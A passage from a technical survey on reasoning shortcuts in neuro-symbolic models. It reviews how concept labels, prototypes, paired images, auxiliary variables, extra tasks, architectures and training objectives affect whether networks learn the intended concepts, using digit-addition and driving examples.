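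On Clevr, a set of rendered scenes with two to four objects, the bottleneck model scored 0.99 on labels, 0.19 on concepts and 0.01 on rules. On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images, it scored 0.62, 0.43 and 0.42 respectively. Because its label score on BDD-OIA was so low, its concept errors there may come from weak learning as much as from shortcuts.

### Correct concepts, wrong rules

Another experiment trained the bottleneck model without the even–odd pairs and then tested it on them. The concept labels were the true digits, and the rule labels were the correct answers for true digits fed directly into the inference layer.

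| Extra supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels train the network to recognise a 2 and a 7, but they don't specify what the rule should do with a 2 followed by a 7. The rule can also remain ambiguous when concepts occur together. If every pedestrian in the driving data crosses at a red light, a rule that ignores pedestrians fits the data as well as the true one, however accurately the network detects them. Rule labels don't guarantee correct concepts either, because the extractor can still merge digits when the parity rule is correct.

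A few concept labels may not help. In a related run on the same incomplete data, the bottleneck model's concept score was still 0.07 with full supervision for 20% of the digit pairs. On the complete parity data, more concept labels improved both concepts and rules. Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive training improved neither score, even in combination. Contrastive training, which teaches the network to treat altered copies of an image alike, did reduce the merging of digits.

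Bortolotti and colleagues analyse multi-task training only in theory. Extra tasks reduce the number of possible remappings, but if the network predicts all the concepts jointly, even an ideal set of tasks leaves every remapping that keeps different combinations of concepts distinct. Reconstruction has the same limit in theory, and in these experiments it didn't even reliably stop the network from merging combinations.

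### Naming the concepts afterwards

Learned concepts have no names until someone compares them with labelled examples. The usual method measures how strongly each learned concept or value correlates with each true one, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. If the learned concepts differ from the true ones only by reordering and relabelling, the pairing can recover their names exactly. An engineer could find the driving network's swapped outputs this way and swap them back before building the ambulance.

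Naming the extractor's output values cannot recover the digits if the extractor merges them. If it outputs the same value for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, any name for that value is wrong for four of the five digits. When all digits are equally common, no naming of the parity shortcut can exceed 20% accuracy, and Deep Symbolic Learning scored 20%. More labels would not help, because the extractor's output does not distinguish the merged digits.

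Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend first training the model not to merge concepts, then naming them. But even when concepts stay distinct, it may not be possible to name them one at a time. For example, an output that fires when exactly one of red light and pedestrian is present has no correct name in the rule's vocabulary. If the other outputs preserve the missing information, an engineer can still decode whole combinations, but needs labelled examples of every combination to do so.

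When the variables really are disentangled, few labels may be enough. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, predict each named concept from all the learned variables at once, with a penalty that removes variables contributing little. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight. For $d$ variables, each described by $p$ features, the matching is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of labelled examples is at least

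$$\frac{64c^2\sigma^2\left(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the labels, $E$ is half the strength of the weakest true match, and $c$ grows as the variables become more correlated. The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. With one feature per variable and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 10 variables to 100 raises it by about 40%. The guarantee assumes that features of different variables have correlations below 1/14 (about 0.07). Few real data sets would satisfy this, but the method also worked in simulations with much stronger correlations.

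The quality of the representation made a large difference in their tests. They applied the linear version of the method to two kinds of variational autoencoder, using simulated data with ten factors. With DMS-VAE, which was designed for such data, 3% of the matches were wrong after 10 labelled examples and none after 20. With iVAE, 41% were wrong after 20 examples and 2% after 1,000. Although almost all the iVAE matches were correct after 1,000 examples, the variables explained on average only 27% of the variation in the factors they were matched to.

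## Choosing which supervision to add

When task labels leave several concept assignments possible, extra information can rule out the wrong ones. An engineer can pay people to label concepts, collect pairs of related images, add a second task, or use data the camera already records, such as timestamps. These options differ in price and in which wrong assignments they still allow.

### Labels for the concepts

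Concept labels are the most direct remedy and usually the most expensive. When some of the training images have concept labels, a term added to the loss penalizes the extractor for each concept it gets wrong on those images.

Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. In the driving task, the "go" scene needs no concept labels because the rule already determines its concepts. Suppose people label six of the seven "stop" scenes and leave out a pedestrian at a green light. An extractor that reads the whole image can still report any of the seven "stop" combinations for that scene, including a red light with no pedestrian. Only one of the seven is correct, so six shortcuts remain. The 21 concepts in the BDD-OIA driving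 data have about 2.1 million combinations.

A more restricted extractor needs fewer labels. If one network processes each digit separately, labels for the ten digits cover all 100 pairs. A network that processes both digits together may need labels for 98 of the pairs, all except 0 + 0 and 9 + 9, which are the only pairs that sum to 0 and 18.

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few labels help. They trained over 52,000 models, nearly all variational autoencoders, on images of shapes, cars and toys, with true factor values for only 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred labels covered 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the researchers observe some of the true factor values.

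The study used the labels in two ways. One was to train models without labels and then pick the best by its mutual information gap (MIG) or DCI score on the labelled images. Even with 100 labels, these scores correlated well with most scores on 10,000 test images. The other was to add a penalty during training:

$$R_s = -\sum_i \big[z_i \log \sigma(r_i(x)) + (1-z_i)\log(1-\sigma(r_i(x)))\big].$$

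Here $z_i$ is the true factor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $r_i(x)$ is the matching coordinate of the representation, and $\sigma$ maps that coordinate to the same range. The penalty ties coordinate $i$ to factor $i$, so it also determines which factor each coordinate is named after. Picking a model by its MIG leaves the names undetermined, because reordering the coordinates doesn't change the MIG.

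With 100 labels, training on them beat using them only for model selection in 70.5% of trials. Networks trained on the labels alone, without the unlabelled images, did worse than both. Imprecise labels reduced the advantage of training on labels surprisingly little. It still won in 67.5% of trials when each label had a 10% chance of being random, and in 64.8% when labels took at most five values. When only two factors were labelled, training on the labels and using them only for selection tied. The paper recommends labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately.

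These images cover every combination of factors evenly, unlike street scenes. If 2% of driving images show a pedestrian at a green light, a random sample of 100 contains about two such images.

### GlanceNets and what labels leave out

Even with full concept labels, a concept's output can carry information about something else, a problem called concept leakage. In one test, a concept bottleneck model learned the concepts "4" and "5" from fully labelled images of those digits. A classifier then used only those two outputs to decide whether *other* digits were odd or even. Without leakage, it should do no better than guessing, but it was right about 64% of the time.

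Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, combined concept labels with a variational autoencoder to address both wrong concepts and leakage. The encoder produces some coordinates for the named concepts and others for everything else in the image. The decoder uses all of them to redraw the image, but the classifier receives only the coordinates for the named concepts. The concept labels are used in the same penalty as in the few-labels study. A final step rejects any image that the network redraws badly or that lies far from every training class. The researchers set the rejection thresholds so that about 95% of training images pass.

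The GlanceNets paper defines alignment as disentanglement plus the requirement that each concept's output rise or fall steadily with its factor, so that people can interpret it. On two benchmark data sets and a set of celebrity photographs, with labels for 1% to 100% of the training images, GlanceNets scored higher on alignment than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons, and label accuracy was comparable in 14. Labels for 1% of the images were enough for high alignment on the benchmarks, but both designs performed poorly at that level on the photographs, even though the researchers had kept only ten attributes that bottleneck models can learn well.

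In the odd–even test, leakage is twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%.

| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, simple shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without the rejection step | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

Better alignment therefore did not reduce leakage. The full model rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and gave the rejected ones random labels. This is a fair way to measure leakage, but a deployed system, such as a self-driving car, needs a safe action for rejected images.

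### When concept labels enter by accident

Concept labels can produce an apparent success even when nobody realises they are there. SATNet, a neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples, won an honourable mention at a leading machine-learning conference in 2019, partly for solving Sudoku puzzles from images of the digits. It had apparently learned to read the digits without being told which digit each image showed. Its developers reported that it solved 63.2% of 1,000 test puzzles.

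Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the published code trained SATNet with digit labels. The training loss compared the network's answer with the completed Sudoku grid in all 81 cells, including those already filled in. In a filled cell, the correct answer is the digit in the image, so the loss trained the network to classify digits. Puzzles had 36.2 filled cells on average, so the 9,000 training puzzles supplied roughly 326,000 digit labels.

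The researchers removed those cells from the loss and trained again:

| | Puzzles given as symbols | Puzzles given as images |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 98.3% | 63.2% |
| Repeated with ten random seeds | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| Filled cells removed from the loss | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The change made no difference when the digits were given as symbols, because the network copies the filled cells without error. With images, accuracy fell to zero even on the training puzzles, so the network had failed to learn anything rather than learned a reasoning shortcut. Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten runs failed. In the other two, the network learned to read digits before it began to solve puzzles.

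In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) later reached full accuracy without the leak by first training the network on the images with self-supervision, which needs no human labels. The original method therefore needed digit labels, even though solving Sudoku from images does not require them. When a model is said to have learned its concepts from task labels alone, it is worth checking whether those labels contain the concepts.

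### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes make a handful of labels influence every training image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding. The prototype $m_c$ of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled examples. A new image then receives concept probabilities according to its distance from each prototype:

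$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert z - m_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

If an image is at squared distance 1 from the prototype for "3" and squared distance 3 from the prototype for "8", and these are the only options, it has an 88% probability of being a 3.

In an ordinary predictor, the concept labels do not directly affect the update for an unlabelled image. The update comes from the rule alone, so it can favour any concept that satisfies the rule. With prototypes, the update also depends on how close the image already is to each concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with a picture of a dog and rules such as "dogs and cats are mammals". The strength of the training signal is about 2.0 for dog, 0.3 for cat, 0.25 for duck and 0.0005 for shark. In a standard network, it would be about 1.0 for all four.

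With one labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, the digit task with 35 shortcuts, and from 25% to 94% on a puzzle about patterns of shapes. Some concepts can go without a labelled example, provided that at least two concepts in each mutually exclusive set have one. The method places the prototypes of the unlabelled concepts at random around the average of the labelled ones.

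The theoretical guarantee depends on the strong assumption that all images of one concept lie closest to the same prototype and that different concepts have different prototypes. This already rules out merging two concepts, so the labelled examples only have to prevent swaps. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled prototype per concept then leaves no more shortcuts than full concept labels would. Clean images of single digits come close to meeting the assumption. Street scenes fit it less well, because a pedestrian may fill few pixels and two images with a pedestrian can differ in almost everything else. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report better concepts on BDD-OIA, but in their survey, Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as failing to prevent all shortcuts on that dataset.

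### Pairs that share some factors

Two video frames taken a moment apart usually differ in only a few factors. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that a model can use such pairs to separate all the factors, even if nobody records which ones changed.

In their model, nature draws $d$ independent factors $z$ and makes an image $x_1 = g(z)$. It then picks a random set $S$ of $d-k$ factors to keep, draws the other $k$ again, and makes a second image $x_2$ from the result. Suppose that a learned model has this same structure and reproduces the distribution of pairs, $p(x_1, x_2)$, exactly. The theorem states that its latent variables then match the true factors up to reordering and invertible rescaling. It requires continuous factors, a smooth and invertible $g$ with a smooth inverse, unlimited data and a known, fixed $k$. It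 also requires that, for the shared sets $S$ and $S'$ of two independently drawn pairs,

$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0 \quad \text{for every factor } i.$$

For each factor, there must be two pairs where it is the only factor unchanged in both. This condition fails if two factors always change together, for example if pedestrians step out exactly when the light turns red. It also restricts $k$, the number of factors that change in each pair. Each pair leaves $d-k$ of the $d$ factors unchanged, so any two pairs have at least $d-2k$ unchanged factors in common. They can have exactly one in common only if $k \ge (d-1)/2$. With seven factors, at least three would have to change in every pair.

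The discs show why the impossibility theorem does not apply. Two discs share a size of 0.5 but have brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.841. In the scrambled coordinates, the same discs are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.212, 0.274), which differ in both coordinates. A model built on the scrambled coordinates would have to keep one scrambled coordinate fixed in each pair. Its single images would look exactly like the real ones, but its pairs would differ from the real pairs.

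The theorem does not cover yes-or-no concepts, but a count gives a similar result for the driving task. Suppose an extractor gives each of the eight scenes a different combination of outputs, and the training data contain every pair of scenes that differ in one concept. If the scenes are the corners of a cube, requiring exactly one output to change in each pair means that the extractor must map neighbouring corners to neighbouring corners. A cube has 48 such symmetries, so only the 48 disentangled extractors remain out of 40,320. The car's labels reduce these to six. Adding concept labels for two scenes (a pedestrian at a green light and an empty road with no lights) leaves only the correct extractor.

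In practice, the number of factors that changed may be unknown, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it. Their method encodes both images, measures the distance between the encodings in each coordinate, and sets a threshold midway between the largest and smallest distances. With distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55. The first two coordinates fall below it, so the method treats them as shared and averages them across the pair.

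The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five data sets, one of which showed a real robotic arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models that estimated the shared factors consistently beat the unsupervised ones. When the researchers chose among them by reconstruction error, without labels, the chosen models did about as well as the best unsupervised models chosen with full access to the true factors. Results improved when fewer factors changed, so the theorem's lower limit on $k$ seems stricter than practice requires. However, the researchers built the pairs from known factor values, whereas natural video may contain factors that always change together.

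### Pairs and rankings for a named factor

If each pair is labelled with the factor its members share, the data also determine which coordinate should represent that factor, which unlabelled pairs leave open. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what such labels guarantee by splitting disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is *consistent* with a factor such as size if size never changes while the coordinate stays fixed. It is *restricted* to size if changing the coordinate alone changes nothing except size.

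Suppose a model draws discs with size $z_1$ and brightness $z_1 + z_2$. Fixing $z_1$ fixes the size, so $z_1$ is consistent with size. But raising $z_1$ also makes the disc brighter, so $z_1$ is not restricted to size.

| Information about a factor | Guarantee for its coordinate | Also determines |
|---|---|---|
| Its value in each image | consistent | name and value |
| Pairs that share it | consistent | name |
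| Which of two images has more of it | consistent | name and order |
| Pairs in which only it changes | restricted | name |

Each guarantee assumes that the model exactly reproduces the images together with the extra information. Labelling only the size of the discs does not guarantee a separate size coordinate, because $z_1$ may also affect brightness. Labelling every factor does guarantee one, because $z_2$ alone then determines brightness. Pairs that share different sets of factors can also be combined. If some pairs share size and colour, and others share colour and position, together they guarantee consistency for colour.

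Rankings suit properties that are easier to compare than to measure, such as a person's distance from the car. For a yes-or-no concept, pairs of images with the same value don't establish whether an output means "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", but a single labelled image is enough to decide between them.

In 864 models trained on simple rendered scenes, the two properties rose and fell together even when the training targeted only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' inductive bias, since the supervision does not account for it. Labeling one concept may therefore produce a coordinate with both properties, but this may not hold for a different network or data set. When every factor had its own pairs or rankings, disentanglement scores were consistently high on all five data sets.

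### Time, place and other recorded variables

Cameras often record the time and place of each image automatically. Research on nonlinear independent component analysis uses this kind of information as an auxiliary variable $u$ to recover factors that cannot be identified from single images. According to Locatello and colleagues' summary, this approach requires the factors to be independent once $u$ is known, so that $p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u)$.

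A Gaussian example shows how an auxiliary variable, here the time of day, helps identify the factors. By day, two factors are independent standard Gaussians, so their joint distribution is a round cloud and any rotation fits equally well. At night, the variance of the first rises to 4. A model could instead learn the sum and difference of the factors, each divided by $\sqrt2$. These are independent by day, but at night their covariance is $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, which shows that they are mixtures. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would have stayed round and the mixtures would have been indistinguishable from the factors. The auxiliary variable must therefore affect different factors differently.

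The hour of the day affects both traffic lights and pedestrians, but the two are probably not independent given the hour, because at any hour people tend to cross when the cars have a red light. Even when the conditions hold, the recovered factors have no names, and the recovery can be poor in practice. In simulations by Fokkema and colleagues, it was poor for iVAE, an autoencoder that uses an auxiliary variable.

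The order of video frames is a related source of information, and a method that uses it still worked on the altered images where the β-VAE failed. However, video takes more computing power to process than single images.

### A second task

A second task with the same concepts helps if it distinguishes combinations of concepts that the first task does not. Training on both tasks is equivalent to training on one task with both rules, so an engineer can count the remaining shortcuts before collecting any labels.

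Suppose each driving image also has a label for whether an ambulance could go in an emergency. One combination lets both vehicles go, three let only the ambulance go, and four stop both. The number of fitting remappings falls from 823,543 to

$$1^1 \times 3^3 \times 4^4 = 6{,}912.$$

That still leaves 6,911 shortcuts, but all of them identify pedestrians correctly and confuse only the lights. This solves the problem for someone building the ambulance, because only a pedestrian stops it, so its label shows whether a pedestrian is present.

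Other tasks help less. Adding the comparison of two digits, for example, left 14 shortcuts in the small addition task. Marconato and colleagues note that nobody yet has an efficient way to construct tasks that remove all shortcuts, and that the new labels can be costly. Adding a task is most attractive when another department has already collected the labels.

### Labels from foundation models

A vision-language model can label each training image for whether it contains a pedestrian, at a fraction of the cost of a person. Marconato and colleagues expect such models to have learned many elementary concepts, such as colour and shape, because they were trained to match vast numbers of images with captions.

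*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared concept bottleneck models trained on machine labels with models trained on expert labels. It concluded that the machine labels were not yet an accurate substitute. Concept accuracy was lower, and depending on the data set, the concepts also leaked more or became more entangled. *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) tested vision-language models on puzzles in which a simple visual rule separates two groups of drawings. Accuracy varied sharply between puzzles. Across eight sets of results, it was always 100% on one puzzle and ranged from 33% to 69% on another.

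Models have improved greatly since those tests, so the figures are a reason to check new labels but not an estimate of current error rates. Checking takes little work. If people label 200 random images and the model's labels match theirs on 190, its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

The kind of labeling error matters as much as the rate. The few-labels study found that random mistakes in 10% of labels did little harm, but a vision model's mistakes may be systematic. If it labels every reflection in a shop window as a pedestrian, the extractor can learn the same error.

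Correct final answers are no evidence that the labels are good. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares a prompted foundation model with Scallop, a system that trains a network through a logic program. In one example about a rendered scene, Scallop described a large blue sphere as small but still got the right answer. The prompted model described the sphere correctly but misjudged a cube and got the answer wrong. In another example, about family relationships, the prompted model extracted the correct facts but the program could not derive an answer from them, while Scallop reached the right answer from invented facts. Marconato and colleagues cite this work as evidence that prompted models invent badly grounded symbols, but in these examples Scallop invented them. The examples were selected from cases where only Scallop was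 right, so they do not show how often either kind of error occurs.

### Matching the supervision to the budget and the risk

Some confusions between concepts are more dangerous than others. Mistaking a red light for a stop sign rarely matters, but mistaking a pedestrian for a red light could kill someone if the extractor is used in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights. It makes sense to list the dangerous confusions first, use human labels for those, and use information that is easier to obtain for the rest.

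| Situation | What to add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A confusion could cause serious harm | Human labels for the concepts involved, including rare combinations | Combinations that nobody labelled |
| Labels are scarce, but the concepts look distinct | Prototypes with one or a few examples each | Concepts that do not form separate clusters |
| Video or repeated shots of the same scene exist | Pairs, then a few labels to name the concepts | Factors that always change together |
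| Labels for a related task already exist | Joint training, after counting the remaining shortcuts | A task that leaves the dangerous confusion in place |
| Many concepts, and errors are tolerable | Foundation-model labels, with a sample checked by hand | Systematic errors |
| Only the time or place of each image is known | An auxiliary variable, then a few labels for names | Factors that stay dependent |

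For the first row, random sampling wastes money because most images show common scenes. Labels should go to the rare combinations, or to the images on which a well-calibrated model is least certain. If the model also learns its rules, part of the budget has to go to task labels for missing combinations, because concept labels do not determine what the rules should output for them.

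## Choosing inductive biases in the architecture and the training objective

When more concept labels are not available, engineers can restrict the network's architecture or change the training objective. Either choice replaces labels with an assumption about the world, for example that the digits in an image can be read one at a time. If the assumption is false, the model can learn the wrong concepts and still predict the task labels perfectly.

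### Reading each object separately

In architectural disentanglement, the concept extractor processes each object in the input separately, usually with the same network, as in the addition examples, where one network classified each digit. This prevents the extractor from swapping the left and right digits, an error that never changes the sum.

Using one shared network to process each digit separately removes most shortcuts because it rules out most remappings. A network that processes both digits together can map each of the 100 digit pairs to any of the 100 pairs, which gives $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ remappings. The shared network allows only $10^{10}$, and only the correct one gives the right sum for all 100 pairs.

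Suppose that in the driving task, one network receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and reports green and red, while a second receives only the road and reports pedestrians. With all eight scenes in training, the car's labels force the second network to be right, because missing a pedestrian at a green light would make the car go. The first network must correctly report green without red, but it can report each of the other three light states as any of those three. That leaves $3^3 = 27$ remappings that fit the labels, instead of 823,543. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts that confuse the states of the light, since green and red are properties of the same object.

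This design requires the image to be divided into objects first. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that it only makes sense for inputs with several independent objects, and that real street scenes need either hand-drawn boxes, which data sets seldom include, or an object detector, which adds errors. A detector that finds pedestrians has usually also learned the concept of a pedestrian from human labels.

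Architectural disentanglement describes how the network is wired and does not guarantee that it learns a disentangled representation. A network that processes one digit at a time can still classify every 2 and every 3 as a 3, which loses the distinction between them. Conversely, a network that processes the whole image can happen to learn one coordinate per factor.

### When label accuracy guarantees concept accuracy

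For a shared extractor, the guarantee mentioned earlier, that a small label error implies a small concept error, depends on a simple property of the rule. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, consider examples made of $k$ objects, each drawn independently from the same distribution. One network reads every object, and a known rule $\beta$ turns the $k$ values into a label. The rule is k-unambiguous if

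$$\beta(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'.$$

The sum of two bits has this property, because 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. The XOR of two bits does not, because both repeated pairs give 0, so a shared network could flip both bits without changing the result. The XOR of three bits has the property, because three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.

The proof turns label errors into a limit on concept errors. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that an object has the value $i$ and the network reads it as $j$. If all $k$ objects have the value $i$ and the network reads them all as $j$, a k-unambiguous rule must give the wrong label. The objects are independent, so this happens with probability $E_{ij}^k$, and the label error $r$ is at least the sum of these terms. The concept error $e$ is the sum of all the $E_{ij}$. With $n$ possible values there are $n(n-1)$ kinds of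 mistake, and the sum of the powers is smallest when the mistakes are spread evenly among them. Hence

$$r \ge \sum_{i \neq j} E_{ij}^k \ge \frac{e^k}{(n(n-1))^{k-1}}.$$

For two bits, the bound is $e \le \sqrt{2r}$, so a label error of 1% allows a concept error of up to 14%. For two digits with ten values each, the bound is $e \le \sqrt{90r}$, so the same label error allows a concept error of up to 95%, which is almost no guarantee.

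Under some rules, that many errors can go undetected. Suppose the label is 1 only when both bits are 1, and only 10% of the bits are 1. A network that always outputs 0 gets 10% of the bits wrong but only 1% of the labels. It has learned nothing, even though the rule is k-unambiguous.

Addition is much safer, because changing one digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call this 1-unambiguity and prove that, together with k-unambiguity, it makes the concept error at most proportional to the label error. With two digits, the network misreads exactly one with probability $2e(1-e)$, and every such mistake gives a wrong sum, so $2e(1-e) \le r$. If $r$ is 1%, then $e$ is either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The weaker bound of 95% rules out the second, so a network that gets 99% of the sums right must read at least about 99.5% of the digits correctly.

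The difference also affects how much data training needs. In Wang and colleagues' guarantees, the number of examples needed to reach a target error $e$ grows roughly as $1/e^k$ for a rule that is only k-unambiguous and as $1/e$ for addition. With four objects per example ($k = 4$), halving the target error takes about 16 times as many examples for the k-unambiguous rule and twice as many for addition.

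All of this depends on the objects being drawn independently. MNIST-EvenOdd violates that assumption because even digits appear only with even digits and odd digits only with odd ones. Addition is still unambiguous, and the same network still processes every digit, but 35 shortcuts fit the data.

### Changing the training objective

A designer can also add a term to the loss that makes wrong concepts costly. The four common choices need no concept labels.

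**Reconstruction** adds a decoder that redraws the input from the concepts. If the network labels both 2 and 3 as 3, the decoder has no way to determine which to draw. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that minimising the reconstruction loss rules out every deterministic remapping that merges two combinations in the training data. It doesn't rule out swaps, because a decoder can learn to draw a 5 whenever the concept is "4".

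To reconstruct an image, the decoder needs the handwriting style as well as the digit, so the network also outputs style coordinates. The proof makes the strong assumption that these coordinates carry no information about the digit. If they do, the decoder can redraw the 2 from them while the concept remains wrong. In street scenes, drawing a small pedestrian correctly also reduces the reconstruction loss only slightly.

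**Contrastive training** makes the network give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. It is easier to optimise than reconstruction and also discourages the network from merging concepts, but nobody has proved that it removes shortcuts. It assumes that the alterations preserve the concepts, but turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, and cropping a street scene can remove the pedestrian. It can also make the network give different outputs for two images that both show a 7.

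**Entropy maximisation** rewards a network for using all its concept values equally often across a batch of images. This suits data in which the values are equally common, but in MNIST-EvenOdd they aren't. If the training sums are equally frequent, the digits 4, 6 and 8 each appear twice as often as 0 or 2. Street scenes with and without pedestrians aren't equally common either. No one has proved that this objective reduces the number of shortcuts.

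**Smoothing** stops the network from becoming too certain about any combination of concepts. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved that it lowers the concept risk. If the true combination always has a probability of at least 0.05, the penalty can't exceed $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. But the extractor described earlier, which splits its probability evenly between a red light and a pedestrian, is smooth and still fits every driving label. Smoothing also conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, which both reward definite concepts.

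| Objective | Assumption | What researchers have proved | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Style coordinates carry no concept information | No merged combinations at the optimum | Swapped concepts |
| Contrastive training | Alterations preserve the concepts | Nothing about shortcuts | Swaps, and some merging |
| Entropy maximisation | Concept values are about equally common | Nothing about shortcuts | Swaps, and some merging |
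| Smoothing | Uncertain concepts are acceptable | A lower concept risk | Mixtures of wrong concepts |

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction and entropy losses on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and with some concept labels. Every model already processed the digits separately. The table gives concept F1 scores in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
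|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction should remove 34 of the 35 shortcuts, leaving only the shift by five, but on its own it made no useful difference. Entropy helped one design, but that design's label score fell from 98.1% to 81.9%. The combinations did far better than their parts, but the best combination for one design was mediocre for another, so an engineer would have to test them on the model at hand.

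On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 48.1% without lowering its label score. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the label score by about three points.

### Assumptions about how the images arise

The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data places no restrictions on how the factors generate images. Researchers have found several restrictions that make the factors identifiable. One of these, that the generating process preserves small distances, can be analysed with tools already introduced.

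Let $x = f(z)$, and suppose that a small step in the factors always moves the image by the same distance, whatever its direction and starting point. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, this means $J^{\mathsf T}J = I$. Now suppose that other factors $\hat z$ produce the same images through another distance-preserving function $\hat f$. The function that converts one description into the other,

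$$m = \hat f^{-1} \circ f,$$

must then preserve small distances too. On a connected region, such a function can only rotate, reflect and shift, so the curved scramblings in the theorem's proof are gone. If the factors are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, linear independent component analysis removes the remaining rotations. Only order, sign and a shift stay unknown. Daniella Horan, Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss gave this argument a full treatment in 2021, in *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*

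In the earlier table of discs, brightness rose by 0.341 in the first step and size rose by the same amount in the second. The scrambled coordinates moved by 0.366 and 0.284 in those steps. If both steps had changed the image equally, the scrambled description would have broken the assumption.

The assumption is false for plain pixel distances, even for pictures as simple as discs. Raising the brightness of a disc with a radius of 10 pixels by 0.1 changes about 314 pixels, which moves the image by $0.1\sqrt{314} \approx 1.8$. For a disc with a radius of 20 pixels, the same step moves the image by about 3.5.

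Anyone with a simulator or a controllable camera scene can run the same test by changing one factor slightly and measuring how much the image changes. Those who can't control the factors can partially check the assumption by measuring triangles made of shortest paths through the set of images. The angles of each triangle should add up to 180 degrees, because a distance-preserving process can bend the space of factors but not stretch it. A different sum rules out the assumption, but passing the check doesn't establish that the factors are independent, which the last step of the argument also requires.

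Another option is to restrict the distribution of the factors. Bohdan Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022 that a mixture of several Gaussian groups can replace an observed auxiliary variable if the function that produces the images is piecewise linear, as in many neural networks. The groups work like day and night in the earlier example, but nobody has to record which group an image belongs to. They make the latent variables identifiable up to a linear transformation and, under further conditions, up to order and scale. If every group has the same round shape, the model can no longer rule out rotations of the latent variables, so an engineer should check whether the fitted groups differ in shape.

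Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues used sparse mechanisms instead, also in 2022. They assume that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or recorded actions, and train the model to prefer few connections. For instance, pressing the button at a crossing affects the light but not the weather. The method needs sequences or recorded actions, and the pattern of connections must differ enough between factors. A planned intervention can test the sparsity assumption. If pressing the button directly changes many factors, the mechanism isn't sparse.

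For scenes with several objects, some proofs assume that each pixel depends on only one object. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, tested a decoder based on this idea, which draws each part separately and adds the results. On simple scenes whose factors include the colours of the wall and floor, the decoder's DCI score was 0.031, since such attributes are not separate objects. On scenes with several solid objects, a classifier using its representation identified 34% of the shapes, or 83% when the encoder also had a mechanism for assigning image regions to objects. Shadows and global lighting, which are easy to look for, break the one-object-per-pixel assumption.

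### Learning from recombined images

Jung and colleagues proposed a more flexible method in October 2025. The network encodes two images, exchanges some of their latent variables, and decodes the result into a mixed image. One loss term rewards mixed images that are realistic according to a separate image-generating model. Another requires that encoding the mixed image returns the latent variables that produced it.

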